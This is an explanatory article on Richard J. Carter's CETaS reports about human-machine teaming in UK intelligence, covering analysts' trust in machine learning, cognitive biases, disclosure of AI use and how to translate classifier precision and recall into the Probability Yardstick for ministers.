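# Richard J. Carter and CETaS on human-machine teaming and AI in UK intelligence

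## Who is Richard J. Carter, and what problem does his CETaS work address?

Richard J. Carter is a British computer scientist who advises government and companies on emerging technology. Between 2022 and 2024 he co-wrote three publications on artificial intelligence (AI) in UK intelligence analysis for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The publications are about how far an analyst should rely on software that learns from data, and what a minister needs to know about it before acting on the analyst's conclusions.

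Carter wrote the first, *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (December 2022), with Anna Knack and Alexander Babuta. Knack was the lead author, according to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*. Human-machine teaming means dividing a task between people and software so that each does the part it does better, and the person can question the software's output. The report is about analysts' trust in machine learning, the kind of AI that finds patterns in examples instead of following rules a programmer has written.

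A short article followed in July 2023 on what large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) might do for analysts. Carter's co-author, bylined only as "Adam C", was the Chief Data Scientist of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. The technology trade body techUK published a version of the article in January 2024, by Adam C and Carter (2024), *Large language models and intelligence analysis*. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, by Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), came out that April and examines how to tell senior decision-makers about the uncertainty that AI brings into intelligence. Carter's co-authors there were Megan Hughes, a CETaS researcher, Amy Harland, a senior diplomat, and Babuta, who directs CETaS. All three publications are joint works, and their findings belong to all their authors.

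Carter was a Senior Visiting Fellow and Strategy Advisor at CETaS, according to the author note in the 2024 report. His techUK byline three months earlier listed him as a Senior Research Consultant. He has spent most of his 25-year career in UK defence and security. He has also produced video games, some of them nominated for BAFTA awards, and worked at the University of Newcastle, where he co-founded the UK's first national nanotechnology centre. His doctorate is in complexity science, the study of systems whose overall behaviour arises from many interacting parts.

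Carter is also the founder and chief executive of Tulpa Ltd, a human-machine teaming company. Companies House's *TULPA LTD* entry shows that the company was incorporated on 14 February 2022, ten months before the first CETaS report, and Companies House lists him as a director from that day. In Cheltenham Chamber's *The Lines Group deliver a branding and website project*, a design agency that worked for Tulpa described its product as AI agents that encode expert knowledge and act in ways their users can inspect, for high-stakes settings such as cyber security. CorpSignals' *Tulpa Ltd*, a summary of company filings, shows that the company was still active in 2026, with two directors and six employees.

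Carter runs a company, Tulpa, in the field he writes about. The 2024 report concludes that AI whose reasoning people cannot follow should not be the sole basis for a major national security decision. A government that adopted that view would have more use for the kind of product Tulpa develops. Readers should know about this interest, but it is not a reason to dismiss the argument, because the author note discloses the company, three co-authors put their names to the conclusion, and researchers were working on explainable AI for years before Tulpa existed.

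### The commission and the question

The Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO), which produces intelligence assessments for the centre of government, and GCHQ commissioned the 2024 report. The UK government described CETaS as independent in *AI will be key to future national security decision making* (2024), and the report carries the usual disclaimer that its views are the authors' own. But leaders on the commissioning side favoured using AI. Madeleine Alessandri, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, and Anne Keast-Butler, the Director of GCHQ, wrote in the foreword that without it "we risk drowning in data".

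The commission helped Hughes and colleagues get access to people in government. They interviewed analysts and officials across departments and ran an exercise with 16 senior officials, few of whom would have made time for an outside academic. Their focus also fits the commission. They asked how analysts should communicate "AI-enriched intelligence", their term for insights derived wholly or partly from machine learning, including large language models, and gave less space to whether the agencies should produce it at all.

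Their case for producing it starts with the amount of data potentially available to analysts, which has grown enormously over two decades. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2019 Deloitte estimate that an all-source analyst could save more than 45 days a year by handing tasks such as transcription and research to AI. They also draw on a 2020 review by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, which Babuta co-wrote. The review identified three uses for AI in intelligence analysis: processing language, sound and images (such as machine translation or speaker recognition); filtering material from bulk collection; and analysing the behaviour of individual subjects.

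### Where AI enters the intelligence cycle

Intelligence reaches ministers through a process that practitioners call the intelligence cycle. Hughes and colleagues reduce it to four steps:

1. Tasking: government sets out what it needs to know.
2. Collection: the intelligence agencies, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, gather material that bears on the question.
3. Analysis and assessment: bodies such as the JIO combine secret and open information with professional judgement to answer it. This is all-source assessment.
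4. Dissemination: the finished product goes to the people who have to decide.

In practice the steps overlap, and staff consult one another across them all the time.

AI can be used at the second step or the third, and the difference matters. Suppose ministers ask whether a foreign state is running fake accounts ahead of an election. During collection, an agency might use one model to translate posts and another to flag accounts that look automated. During assessment, an analyst might ask a language model to summarise several hundred earlier reports on the same state. The main judgement in the resulting paper may depend on all three models, although the analyst chose only the last one and the ministers have seen none of them.

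Assessment staff then have to weigh the models' output against the other information they hold, and communicate its limits. How much of this already happens in the UK is not public. Hughes and colleagues treated the maturity of AI use among assessment bodies as beyond the scope of an unclassified report.

The chain ends with a strategic decision-maker, the report's term for a minister or senior official whose contribution materially affects a major national security decision. Examples include the Foreign Secretary at a meeting of the National Security Council and the top civil servant in a department. These decision-makers may be deciding whether to authorise military activity or how to protect the public in an emergency. They are short of time, and most are not technical specialists.

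### Iraq and the rules for uncertain intelligence

The UK already had rules for passing uncertain information up this chain, and they owe a good deal to an intelligence failure before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Joint Intelligence Committee had issued assessments of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction, and Lord Butler's 2004 review found that several key judgements in them did not properly reflect the limits of the underlying intelligence. As Hughes and colleagues read it, the review stressed access to a wide range of information, openness about how reliable each source is, and a culture in which colleagues challenge one another. Assessments were to separate confirmed fact, interpretation and speculation.

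Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, which reported in 2016, had a wider remit than Butler's review and paid more attention to the people who receive intelligence. It called for decision-makers to debate major decisions collectively and to understand how robust their evidence is. Butler's and Chilcot's lessons both apply readily to AI. If nobody can inspect how a model works, it is hard to state how reliable it is as a source, which was Butler's concern. A minister who cannot follow an explanation of the model will struggle to examine the evidence as Chilcot asked.

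In response to Butler, the government created the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post and team that the Joint Intelligence Organisation has housed since 2005. PHIA sets standards for a profession of more than 1,700 analysts across government. Its Common Analytical Standards require analysis to be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. According to PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, they apply to everyone in the profession who carries out all-source assessment.

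AI makes some of these standards easier to meet and others harder. It helps with comprehensiveness because software can cover far more material than a person can read, and Hughes and colleagues argue that rejecting AI tools of proven value would itself breach the standard. It can weaken rigour, since a tool tuned to familiar patterns may keep searching the same kind of material and ignore the rest. Independence suffers if a model repeats the biases in its training data and analysts hesitate to contradict it. Relevance depends on the analyst knowing the subject better than the model does, and timeliness can be lost if someone has to check every output by hand.

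The hardest conflict is between being comprehensive and being auditable. A model that lets an analyst cover a million documents may leave no record for a colleague to check, especially when its output combines sources of differing reliability or goes directly into another model.

### Probability and confidence

PHIA gives analysts two tools for expressing doubt. The Probability Yardstick ties set phrases to ranges of probability, because readers differ widely in the number they attach to a word like "likely". PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out seven ranges:

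| Phrase | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% and above |

The ranges leave gaps, so an analyst who has 22 per cent in mind must choose the range above or below it. Readers also need to learn what some of the phrases mean. A casual reader could easily miss that a "realistic possibility" is an event the analyst thinks is less likely than not to happen. PHIA used academic research to match the terms as closely as it could to an average reader's understanding. Defence Intelligence, the Ministry of Defence's intelligence arm, has used the scale in its public updates on the war in Ukraine.

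The Analytical Confidence Rating (AnCR) is the framework for stating how well founded an assessment is, as distinct from how probable the event is. Anyone who has examined a fair coin can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50 per cent. An analyst might also put the chance of a coup in a closed country at 50 per cent, but on much weaker evidence, the word of two sources who have never met the plotters. In its Common Analytical Standards, PHIA asks for the Yardstick to express probability and a robust method for making explicit the quality of the information and reasoning behind a judgement.

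AI output does not translate directly into a Yardstick phrase or a confidence rating. Suppose a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, gives an account a score of 0.87 for "automated". The score reflects the data the model learned from, so an analyst in a hurry who reads it as a Yardstick figure and writes "highly likely" might be wrong. If this year's fake accounts behave differently from last year's, the true rate at that score could be well below 87%. Before choosing a phrase or a confidence rating, the analyst needs to know how often the model has been right at that score on similar material. Much of the 2024 study concerns how to make that conversion and how much of it to show the minister.

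### Trusting the machine the right amount

Military planners describe the division of labour in human-machine teaming in similar terms to the CETaS work. The UK government's *Concept information note 4* (2024), a defence paper on decision-making, assigns complex analytical problems to AI and leaves people to concentrate on uncertainty, where creativity, intuition and experience count for more. This split is harder to maintain in intelligence work, because the machine's output is itself uncertain and people have to assess it as well as the situation it describes.

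That judgement can fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine did not flag. Hughes and colleagues warn of over-reliance, in which analysts who think a system infallible because of its computing power may stop challenging it. The second tendency is easier to overlook. An analyst may carefully check all fifty documents a filter selected and never learn that it left out the important one.

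Hughes and colleagues, like others in the field, want people to have calibrated trust, meaning that they rely on an AI system as much as its reliability at the task justifies. Blanket suspicion would not achieve this, and Hughes and colleagues give the example of decision-makers who disregard one system's output because a different system has recently failed in public. *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teams*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly says that American soldiers need "the proper degree of trust" in their machine teammates. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (2025), more recent work from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, discusses calibrated trust for analysts who use foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that include language models.

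Calibration requires some way of telling when the machine is wrong, which is hard with language models because they can produce convincing but false answers. Adam C and Carter warned that a user who does not know more than the tool may believe such answers. Analysts have the most to gain from using the tool on subjects they do not know, but those are also the subjects where they are least able to catch its mistakes.

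## When should an analyst trust a machine learning system?

A system can deserve an analyst's trust for one task and not for another. Software that reliably finds posts about an election may be bad at identifying which ones a foreign state paid for. In their December 2022 report, Knack, Carter and Babuta stressed that how analysts handle a model's output depends heavily on the setting, so developers need to understand analysts' real working conditions. According to UKAuthority, the report's evidence came from consultations with stakeholders. This evidence shows what people in the field thought they needed, but not whether machine learning improved anyone's analysis.

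### Filtering, triage and prioritising

Knack, Carter and Babuta saw real potential for machine learning in sifting large amounts of data. Software can filter out irrelevant material, triage the rest and put the most important items first. Hughes and colleagues drew on this finding in 2024 when they wrote that AI is likely to be most useful for these tasks. The tasks suit software that makes mistakes because an analyst still reads the output, and a useless document that gets through the filter wastes only a minute or two.

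Wrongly discarded documents are a more serious problem. Suppose 100 documents in a collection of 10,000 are relevant, and a filter selects 500, including 90 of the relevant ones. The analyst then has only a twentieth of the collection to read. The filter's recall, the share of relevant documents it finds, is 90 per cent, and its precision, the share of selected documents that are relevant, is 18 per cent. After reading all 500, the analyst can calculate the precision but not the recall, because they don't know how many relevant documents are among the 9,500 the filter discarded.

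Whether ten missed documents are acceptable depends on what would have happened without the filter. Participants told Hughes and colleagues that time pressure already limits analysts to the sources they think most relevant. An analyst with time for 500 documents and no filter would choose them by habit and could easily miss far more than ten. The filter is then the better choice, unless the ten documents it misses are all of one kind. For example, a filter trained on last year's reporting may discard the documents that describe something new.

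### Explanations for different readers

To judge whether a filter is likely to fail in this way, an analyst needs some account of how it works. Knack, Carter and Babuta found that technical explanations of machine learning tended to focus on mathematics. SHAP, a widely used technique that Hughes and colleagues also mention, divides a model's score among the features of the case in front of it. If a classifier scores a social media account at 0.87 for "automated", the explanation might look like this:

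0.87 = 0.30 (average account) + 0.32 (regular posting times) + 0.15 (new account) + 0.10 (repeated phrases)

A data scientist can use these numbers to decide what to test. If posting times seem to carry too much weight, they can test the model on people who schedule their posts. An analyst learns less from the numbers, because they show how the score was calculated but not whether it is right, whether the training data included accounts from this country, or how an operator might fool the model.

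Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, suggests another reason why such explanations fail. Experts under pressure, such as firefighters and surgeons, rarely assign weights to separate factors. They recognise a situation as being like one they have met before, then imagine how a response would turn out. Some AI tools are designed for a different kind of thinking, and analysts who worked with them said they felt they were "baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius". An analyst who thinks like these experts might get more from seeing twenty earlier accounts with similar scores, marked to show which turned out to be automated.

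Knack, Carter and Babuta recommended tailoring explanations to the reader's expertise, and distinguished between data scientists, analysts and oversight bodies. An oversight body would want to know, for example, whether the agency had legal authority to run the model on the data, which the other two groups don't need to know for their daily work. Knack told UKAuthority that the challenge was to give users the right amount of technical information about a model's performance, so that they keep an appropriate level of trust in it.

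The report's other recommendations are about how agencies organise the work. Developers should design machine learning into analysts' existing tools and workflows from the start, and analysts should help to prototype and test both the models and the screens they will use. During prototyping, an analyst can still point out that nobody will check a score hidden behind two menus. Agencies should also standardise the language they use for machine learning. If one team uses "accuracy" to mean precision and another uses it to mean recall, the first will describe the filter above as 18 per cent accurate and the second as 90 per cent. Data science should be available as a support service, which would give analysts who doubt a score someone to ask. Adoption also has to take account of existing policies and practices, including legal authorisations.

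### Language models in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT weeks before the 2022 report came out, giving analysts software that could write text as well as sort it. In July 2023 Adam C and Carter set out five uses for language models in intelligence work. Assistance with writing and repetitive tasks would help any large organisation, as would assistance with software development and cyber security. In text analytics, an analyst would ask for a summary and then question the model further on a theme. They reserved "game-changing" for knowledge search, in which a model would extract facts from enormous collections, track how those facts change, and identify the most influential people and organisations.

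The remaining use is drafting intelligence reports. Adam C and Carter thought agencies were unlikely to trust a model with finished reports for the foreseeable future, but they saw a possible role for one in early drafts, similar to that of "an extremely junior analyst" whose work needs supervision and substantial revision. The Telegraph, as quoted in Wavell Room's *AI Spy*, reported that chatbots were good enough only to replace such analysts. This misses the point of the comparison, which was how closely someone would have to supervise the model.

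Adam C and Carter wanted language models to improve significantly in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness before agencies built them into everyday work. Helpfulness meant following the user's instructions. Their discussion of honesty covered the models' tendency to give convincing but false answers. Harmlessness covered biased or toxic output, as well as errors that lead a user to act in a damaging way.

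They also wanted analysts to be able to ask a model what facts it holds, why it holds them, and what evidence supports or contradicts its conclusions, with sources the analysts can verify. The model should take in new information quickly, since models at the time were limited to their training data. It should also resist tampering and handle long chains of reasoning, for which the authors suggested combining neural networks with older systems that follow explicit logical rules.

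### What has changed since

The forecast about finished reports held for less than three years. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). No human took part in writing it, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Ellis expects all the agency's analytic platforms to have AI "coworkers" within two years. They are to help draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. The CIA tested 300 AI projects in a single year. In September 2024, *The Future of Intelligence Analysis*, from the American think tank SCSP, still discussed AI's potential to change intelligence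 work.

A model that can write a whole report does more than the early drafting expected of a junior analyst, but the CIA still supervises it. Ellis said that people would continue to make the important decisions and that the AI coworker "won't do the thinking for our analysts." Less is public about British practice, although Semafor reports that MI6 was already using AI in 2024.

Stale knowledge is also less of a problem now. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and passes the relevant ones to the model along with the question, so the model can answer from a report filed that morning and cite it. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question posed by US Air Force intelligence staff, calls such models exceptionally good at quick overviews. The staff still want to know how to verify that a summary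 is traceable to its sources. A genuine citation may not support the sentence it follows, and a reader has to open the document to find out.

Progress on honesty is harder to judge, because better writing makes errors less noticeable. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-assisted analysis may contain confident language and structured arguments that mimic human reasoning. This makes it much harder for readers to tell whether the writer understands the subject. The article also warns that writing with AI can reduce the exchanges with mentors through which junior analysts develop judgement. If models take over the most junior analysts' drafting, agencies may eventually have too few senior analysts who can supervise the models.

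### How over-reliance develops

A more capable model can make over-reliance worse, because an analyst who rarely finds errors in its output has less reason to check for them. Hughes and colleagues explain this partly with a table of three cognitive biases that AI can amplify.

Analysts were prone to confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and remembering whatever fits an existing belief, long before AI, but a model can reinforce it. For example, an analyst who suspects that a particular state is behind some fake accounts might ask a model and within seconds get a fluent summary that supports the suspicion. Drawing on an interview with a government participant, Hughes and colleagues warn that people who get such fast, convenient answers may pay less attention to alternative sources. A model trained on past military intelligence may also repeat historical assessments when it should be examining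 the present. And if users give higher ratings to answers they already agree with, their feedback trains the model to produce answers that match their views.

The analyst then becomes less able to challenge the model, because they have gathered little that could contradict it, and its reasoning cannot be examined for flaws if the model is opaque. An analyst prone to automation bias, which is not in the table, may not try to challenge it at all.

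Anchoring bias can carry the error up to decision-makers. People with this bias rely too heavily on the first information they receive and adjust too little when more arrives. In the table's example, an AI-enriched report predicts an imminent attack, and decision-makers still feel threatened after human analysts suggest the risk is lower.

A biased model may appear to be improving. If it influences what an agency collects, the agency will receive more data with the same bias, and Hughes and colleagues point out that the model may then assign higher confidence scores to its predictions. An analyst watching those scores would see no sign of the problem. *Judgment Under tempo*, which Edmondson wrote as a senior analyst in US naval intelligence, makes a related point about digital platforms in general. Platforms that reward speed and legibility can gradually make deeper understanding and restraint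 harder to sustain, and the pressure rarely shows up as an immediate error.

Availability bias, the last in the table, instead makes people more likely to distrust one system because another has failed. Analysts therefore need ways to tell good output from bad.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to avoid an opaque model when an explainable method would answer the question. One official Hughes and colleagues interviewed called this kind of judgement "context assurance". To find accounts that posted identical text in the same minute, for example, an analyst can run an ordinary search that a colleague can repeat step by step, whereas a machine learning classifier would only add uncertainty.

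When analysts do need a model, another interviewee wanted "meaningful bumps in the road", deliberate pauses in which people question the output. Hughes and colleagues also recommend triangulation, in which analysts compare the outputs of several models and a person reviews them. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes. If two models are each wrong one time in ten, for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong about the same item only one time in a hundred. If they learned from the same flawed data, they could both be wrong one time in ten, and their agreement would add nothing. Analysts know this problem from human sources, where two informants who heard a rumour from the same person count as one source.

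A track record helps analysts gauge a model's accuracy, but it goes out of date. Hughes and colleagues cite 2022 research which found that machine learning models degraded over time in 91 per cent of cases, as new data drifted away from their training data.

All this checking reduces the time saved. To look for the ten documents the filter missed, an analyst could read a random 500 of the 9,500 discards, but that would double the reading, and the sample would more likely than not contain none of the ten. It makes more sense for an organisation to test the filter on a collection that people have already labelled, and to repeat the test as the material changes, than to leave each analyst to check alone.

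Agencies in a hurry will be tempted to cut the pauses. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying, "We have to move fast." He added that no approach to new technology is risk-free.

### Experiments on reliance

Experiments support deliberate pauses more than explanations. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people make decisions about the nutritional content of meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants saw its recommendation and an explanation straight away. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These obstacles reduced over-reliance significantly compared with explanations alone. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the obstacles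 mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Training might help more people benefit; Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, calls the case for teaching analysts AI literacy "pressing".

Explanations can make over-reliance worse. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve them further, and made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

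Statements of uncertainty did better, although the wording mattered. In *I'm Not Sure, But...* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

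Human review has limits too. Hughes and colleagues write that statistical tools reliably improve human decisions, citing research that goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book. Much of that research compared people with formulas and did not test the two working together. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 paper by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments that did. People with AI outperformed people alone, which supports Hughes and colleagues. On average, though, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. It tended to improve on the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. If a filter already picks out relevant documents better than people do, an analyst who overrules it item by item could make the results worse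 as well as slower.

Most volunteers in these experiments were not intelligence analysts, and the researchers knew the right answers. Dstl tried to measure AI's effect on analysts directly, using speed, accuracy, speech, heart rate and reported workload. It found experiments less helpful than it had hoped. Few military staff were free to take part, and nobody could say what would have happened if a commander had chosen differently.

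Dstl distinguishes puzzles, which have an answer that someone can check, from mysteries, which may not. An analyst who uses a model to find tanks in satellite images can learn fairly soon how often it is right and adjust their trust to match. The analyst gets no such feedback on a model's forecast of a country's foreign policy in ten years' time, so they have to judge the forecast on its evidence and reasoning, as they would a colleague's.

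## How should uncertainty from AI be explained to decision-makers?

An analyst who doubts a model can open the documents behind its answer or ask a data scientist to test it, but a minister has a few pages and little time, and depends on the analyst for any information about the model. Hughes and colleagues asked when analysts need to mention AI, how they should describe its reliability, and how much a decision-maker must already know to understand the description.

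### The 2024 study

Hughes and colleagues did their research from June 2023 to January 2024. They reviewed the literature on trust in AI and held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. In the final month they ran a tabletop exercise, in which 16 senior officials from across government discussed how they would respond to an invented situation.

The scenario was about election security, and officials received assessments supposedly based on a machine learning classifier's output. The researchers invented the system and its results but kept them technically plausible. They mainly wanted to find out how much technical detail officials would need before trusting such intelligence in a high-stakes decision. They left deliberate attacks on AI systems for future research. This is a significant gap for this scenario because people who run fake accounts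 have a strong incentive to learn what a classifier detects.

Officials examined the AI-enriched intelligence much more closely than they usually do other sources. A minority asked how developers had trained and evaluated the models, and how agencies had used the system before. All the officials were uncomfortable with output from a model that nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration they could follow, from open sources or secret reporting.

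Officials generally had more confidence in AI's ability to detect that something had happened than in its ability to determine why. This is reasonable, because a developer can test a classifier on accounts whose owners are already known, but few past campaigns have confirmed motives. Officials would have let the classifier's output trigger an investigation or guide further collection, but would not have taken high-stakes action on it alone.

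Technical knowledge varied widely in the group. The participants who had it led the discussion, and others dropped out of parts of it. One said they knew so little about AI that they "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." This is a problem for the collective debate that Chilcot wanted, because a minister who stays silent on the technical points contributes little to the judgement that depends on them.

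Sixteen officials and one scenario are a narrow basis for conclusions about how government treats AI. The officials knew that researchers were watching, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that this may have changed the officials' behaviour. The exercise also had no control group reading the same assessment with a human source in place of the classifier, so the researchers could not measure how much of the extra scrutiny was due to AI. The exercise did not test reactions to a language model's fluent summary, which might arouse less suspicion than a classifier's result.

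### The case against leaving AI out

Decision-makers who distrust AI might prefer analysts to do without it. Hughes and colleagues object to this on the basis of the standard of comprehensive coverage. PHIA asks analysts to base their assessments on "all sources of available and relevant information". If a tool demonstrably finds things that other methods miss, an analyst who refuses to use it leaves out available, relevant information. One participant warned of "intelligence failure", and several said that analysts already make too little use of open sources.

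The argument applies only to tools that have been shown to work. Hughes and colleagues state this condition in the body of their report, but in the executive summary they warn more broadly that choosing not to use AI risks breaching the standard. PHIA also expects analysts to consider the quality of their sources and the possibility of deception, and to identify critical gaps. An analyst who read 500 posts and explained what they had left out would arguably meet the standard better than one who ran an unreliable classifier on a million posts.

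AI can also make coverage look wider than it is if a model keeps searching what Hughes and colleagues call the same haystack. For example, a classifier trained on last year's fake accounts on one social network could check every post there and find nothing because the campaign has moved to private messaging groups. A minister who hears that AI checked ten million posts may be reassured, even though nobody searched those groups. Analysts should therefore explain what the model searched as well as how well it performed.

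### When to say that AI was involved

Hughes and colleagues think disclosure should depend on the context and on how far AI influenced the conclusions, so they don't want analysts to label every use of it. Mentioning a model that was used only to corroborate a source may burden the reader with a detail that makes no difference. A practical test is whether an error in the model's output could invalidate the main judgement. If it could, the reader needs to know that AI was used.

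Disclosure can distort decisions as well as inform them. Hughes and colleagues, drawing on an interview, warn that detailed information about a tool may lead decision-makers to give it more weight and discard other sources. In the exercise, officials were instead more suspicious than usual. A bare label doesn't help readers avoid either mistake because it doesn't indicate how reliable the tool is.

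Participants in the research nevertheless generally agreed that most final products need only state that AI played a part, reasoning that the analyst has already taken the model's error rates into account. Ministers treat other intelligence this way, but it requires them to trust the analyst's work, and the officials in the exercise wanted much more assurance than that.

American agencies have tried several forms of disclosure. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, puts a template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) around products made without human involvement. Its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described the practice in June 2025, according to Breaking Defense. The label is easy to understand, but readers can't learn from it how often such products are wrong.

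A US standard for citing open-source intelligence calls for much more detail. It covers how intelligence officers should cite generative AI and classification models, Federal News Network reported. According to Pangea Research, the standard treats an AI tool as a source, and a citation should give enough detail for the reader to judge what the tool contributed and how far to trust it. For an image recognition model, this might include its accuracy rate and the threshold the analyst applied. Another analyst could use this information, but few ministers would want it on the first page of a report.

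Under the Biden administration, the Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) required agencies to tell readers when intelligence analysis was based solely on AI outputs. Because of the word "solely", an assessment that combined a classifier's output with a paragraph of human comment might have needed no warning, even if an error in the classifier would have invalidated the assessment. Hughes and colleagues' approach would cover such an assessment.

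In June 2026 President Trump rescinded the memorandum on which the framework was based, along with its "associated guidance". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) contains no disclosure rule, but it gave officials 90 days to issue a new policy on governing AI in national security systems.

Hughes and colleagues wanted PHIA to set the threshold for the UK. PHIA's analytical standards, published in March 2025, do not mention AI, but they tell analysts to record their methods and allow them to mention those methods in the product.

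### A report in layers

No single level of detail would have suited all 16 officials. Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend a layered report. The assessment should make sense to someone with no technical background, and readers who want more detail should be able to ask for it, perhaps in a technical annex. In an election case, the main text might give the judgement and the most important doubt about it, while the annex gives error rates and the origin of the training data.

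One interviewee thought a report that requires any skill from its reader "has gone wrong". Hughes and colleagues accept that assessments must be accessible, but think AI may also require decision-makers to have some basic technical understanding. They cite evidence to the UK's Covid-19 Inquiry that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, struggled to understand key terms, statistics and graphs. Simpler reports and training would both help such a reader.

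Layering could also reproduce the problem seen in the exercise. Officials who already know what to look for are the most likely to ask for the annex, and they may then dominate the meeting. Analysts can reduce this risk by putting in the main text any limitation that might change the decision. For example, the main text could say that a system would probably miss accounts whose owners write each post by hand, which anyone can understand.

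### From many metrics to one rating

The main text also needs a brief indication of how far to rely on the model. Hughes and colleagues propose to produce it through "dimensionality reduction", a term from statistics for condensing many variables into a few. The process works like this:

1. The analyst receives technical metrics, such as error rates at different thresholds, and information about where the model and its training data came from.
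2. These metrics reduce to two: the model's accuracy and its historic consistency.
3. The analyst combines the two into a single rating of "statistical confidence" in the model's output.

The rating then helps the analyst choose a Probability Yardstick term and write the Analytical Confidence Rating (AnCR) statement. Ministers already receive both as expressions of uncertainty.

Assessment staff condense other evidence in a similar way. PHIA explains that an analyst choosing an AnCR evaluates the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject, then rates confidence as high, moderate or low. A minister can use the rating without reading every source report.

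But the new rating fits awkwardly into this framework, and Hughes and colleagues offer no formula for calculating it. Poor training data weakens the information base, whereas an opponent who keeps changing tactics makes the subject more volatile. A single figure for the model merges these problems, and the analyst then has to separate them because PHIA expects an AnCR statement to give the specific source of the uncertainty. An analyst might also count the same doubt twice, by choosing a more cautious probability and then lowering the confidence rating.

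### What an accuracy figure can hide

In an illustrative example that does not come from the exercise, 100 of 10,000 social media accounts belong to a hostile campaign. A classifier finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 198 of the other 9,900.

| | Hostile | Not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 198 | 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The classifier's accuracy, the share of all accounts it gets right, is (90 + 9,702) / 10,000 = 97.9 per cent. Its recall is 90 per cent because it finds 90 of the 100 hostile accounts, but its precision is only 31 per cent because 90 of the 288 accounts it flags are hostile.

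A reader who saw only the accuracy figure might think a flagged account is "almost certain" to be hostile, because 97.9 per cent falls in the Yardstick's top range. Without other evidence, the correct term is "unlikely". A minister who persuaded the platform to suspend all 288 accounts would silence 198 uninvolved users during an election.

Accuracy is high here mainly because most accounts are harmless and the classifier does not flag most of those. A program that flagged nothing would be right about 9,900 accounts. It would be 99 per cent accurate, which is more accurate than the classifier, but would never find a hostile account.

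The best threshold depends on how the classifier will be used. Suppose analysts raise the threshold, so that the classifier finds only 60 hostile accounts but wrongly flags just 20 others. Precision rises to 75 per cent and recall falls to 60 per cent. Accuracy rises to 99.4 per cent, even though the classifier now misses 40 hostile accounts instead of ten. The higher threshold is better for deciding which accounts to act against first, and the original one is better for starting an investigation, the use officials in the exercise preferred.

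Historic consistency can mislead in a similar way. If 1,000 of the 10,000 accounts had been hostile at the previous election, the original classifier, with the same error rates, would have found 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the rest. That is 900 hostile accounts and 180 others, a precision of 83 per cent. The classifier would have performed consistently across both elections, but a flagged account would have gone from "highly likely" to "unlikely" to be hostile because hostile accounts had become rarer.

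The same arithmetic supports the officials' demand for corroboration. Suppose analysts also have payment records that implicate 80 per cent of hostile accounts and 5 per cent of the others. Among the 288 flagged accounts, the records would implicate 72 hostile ones and about ten others, so an account flagged by both methods has an 88 per cent chance of being hostile. That figure holds only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. The officials' greater confidence in detection should be treated with more caution, since even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when its target is rare.

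Hughes and colleagues expect analysts to have precision and recall at different thresholds, rather than a single accuracy figure, and hold them responsible for interpreting these metrics before anything reaches a minister. An analyst with the full table would not write "almost certain" about a flagged account. They could ask colleagues to check all 288 flagged accounts by hand, which should remove most of the false alarms but would not recover the ten accounts the classifier missed.

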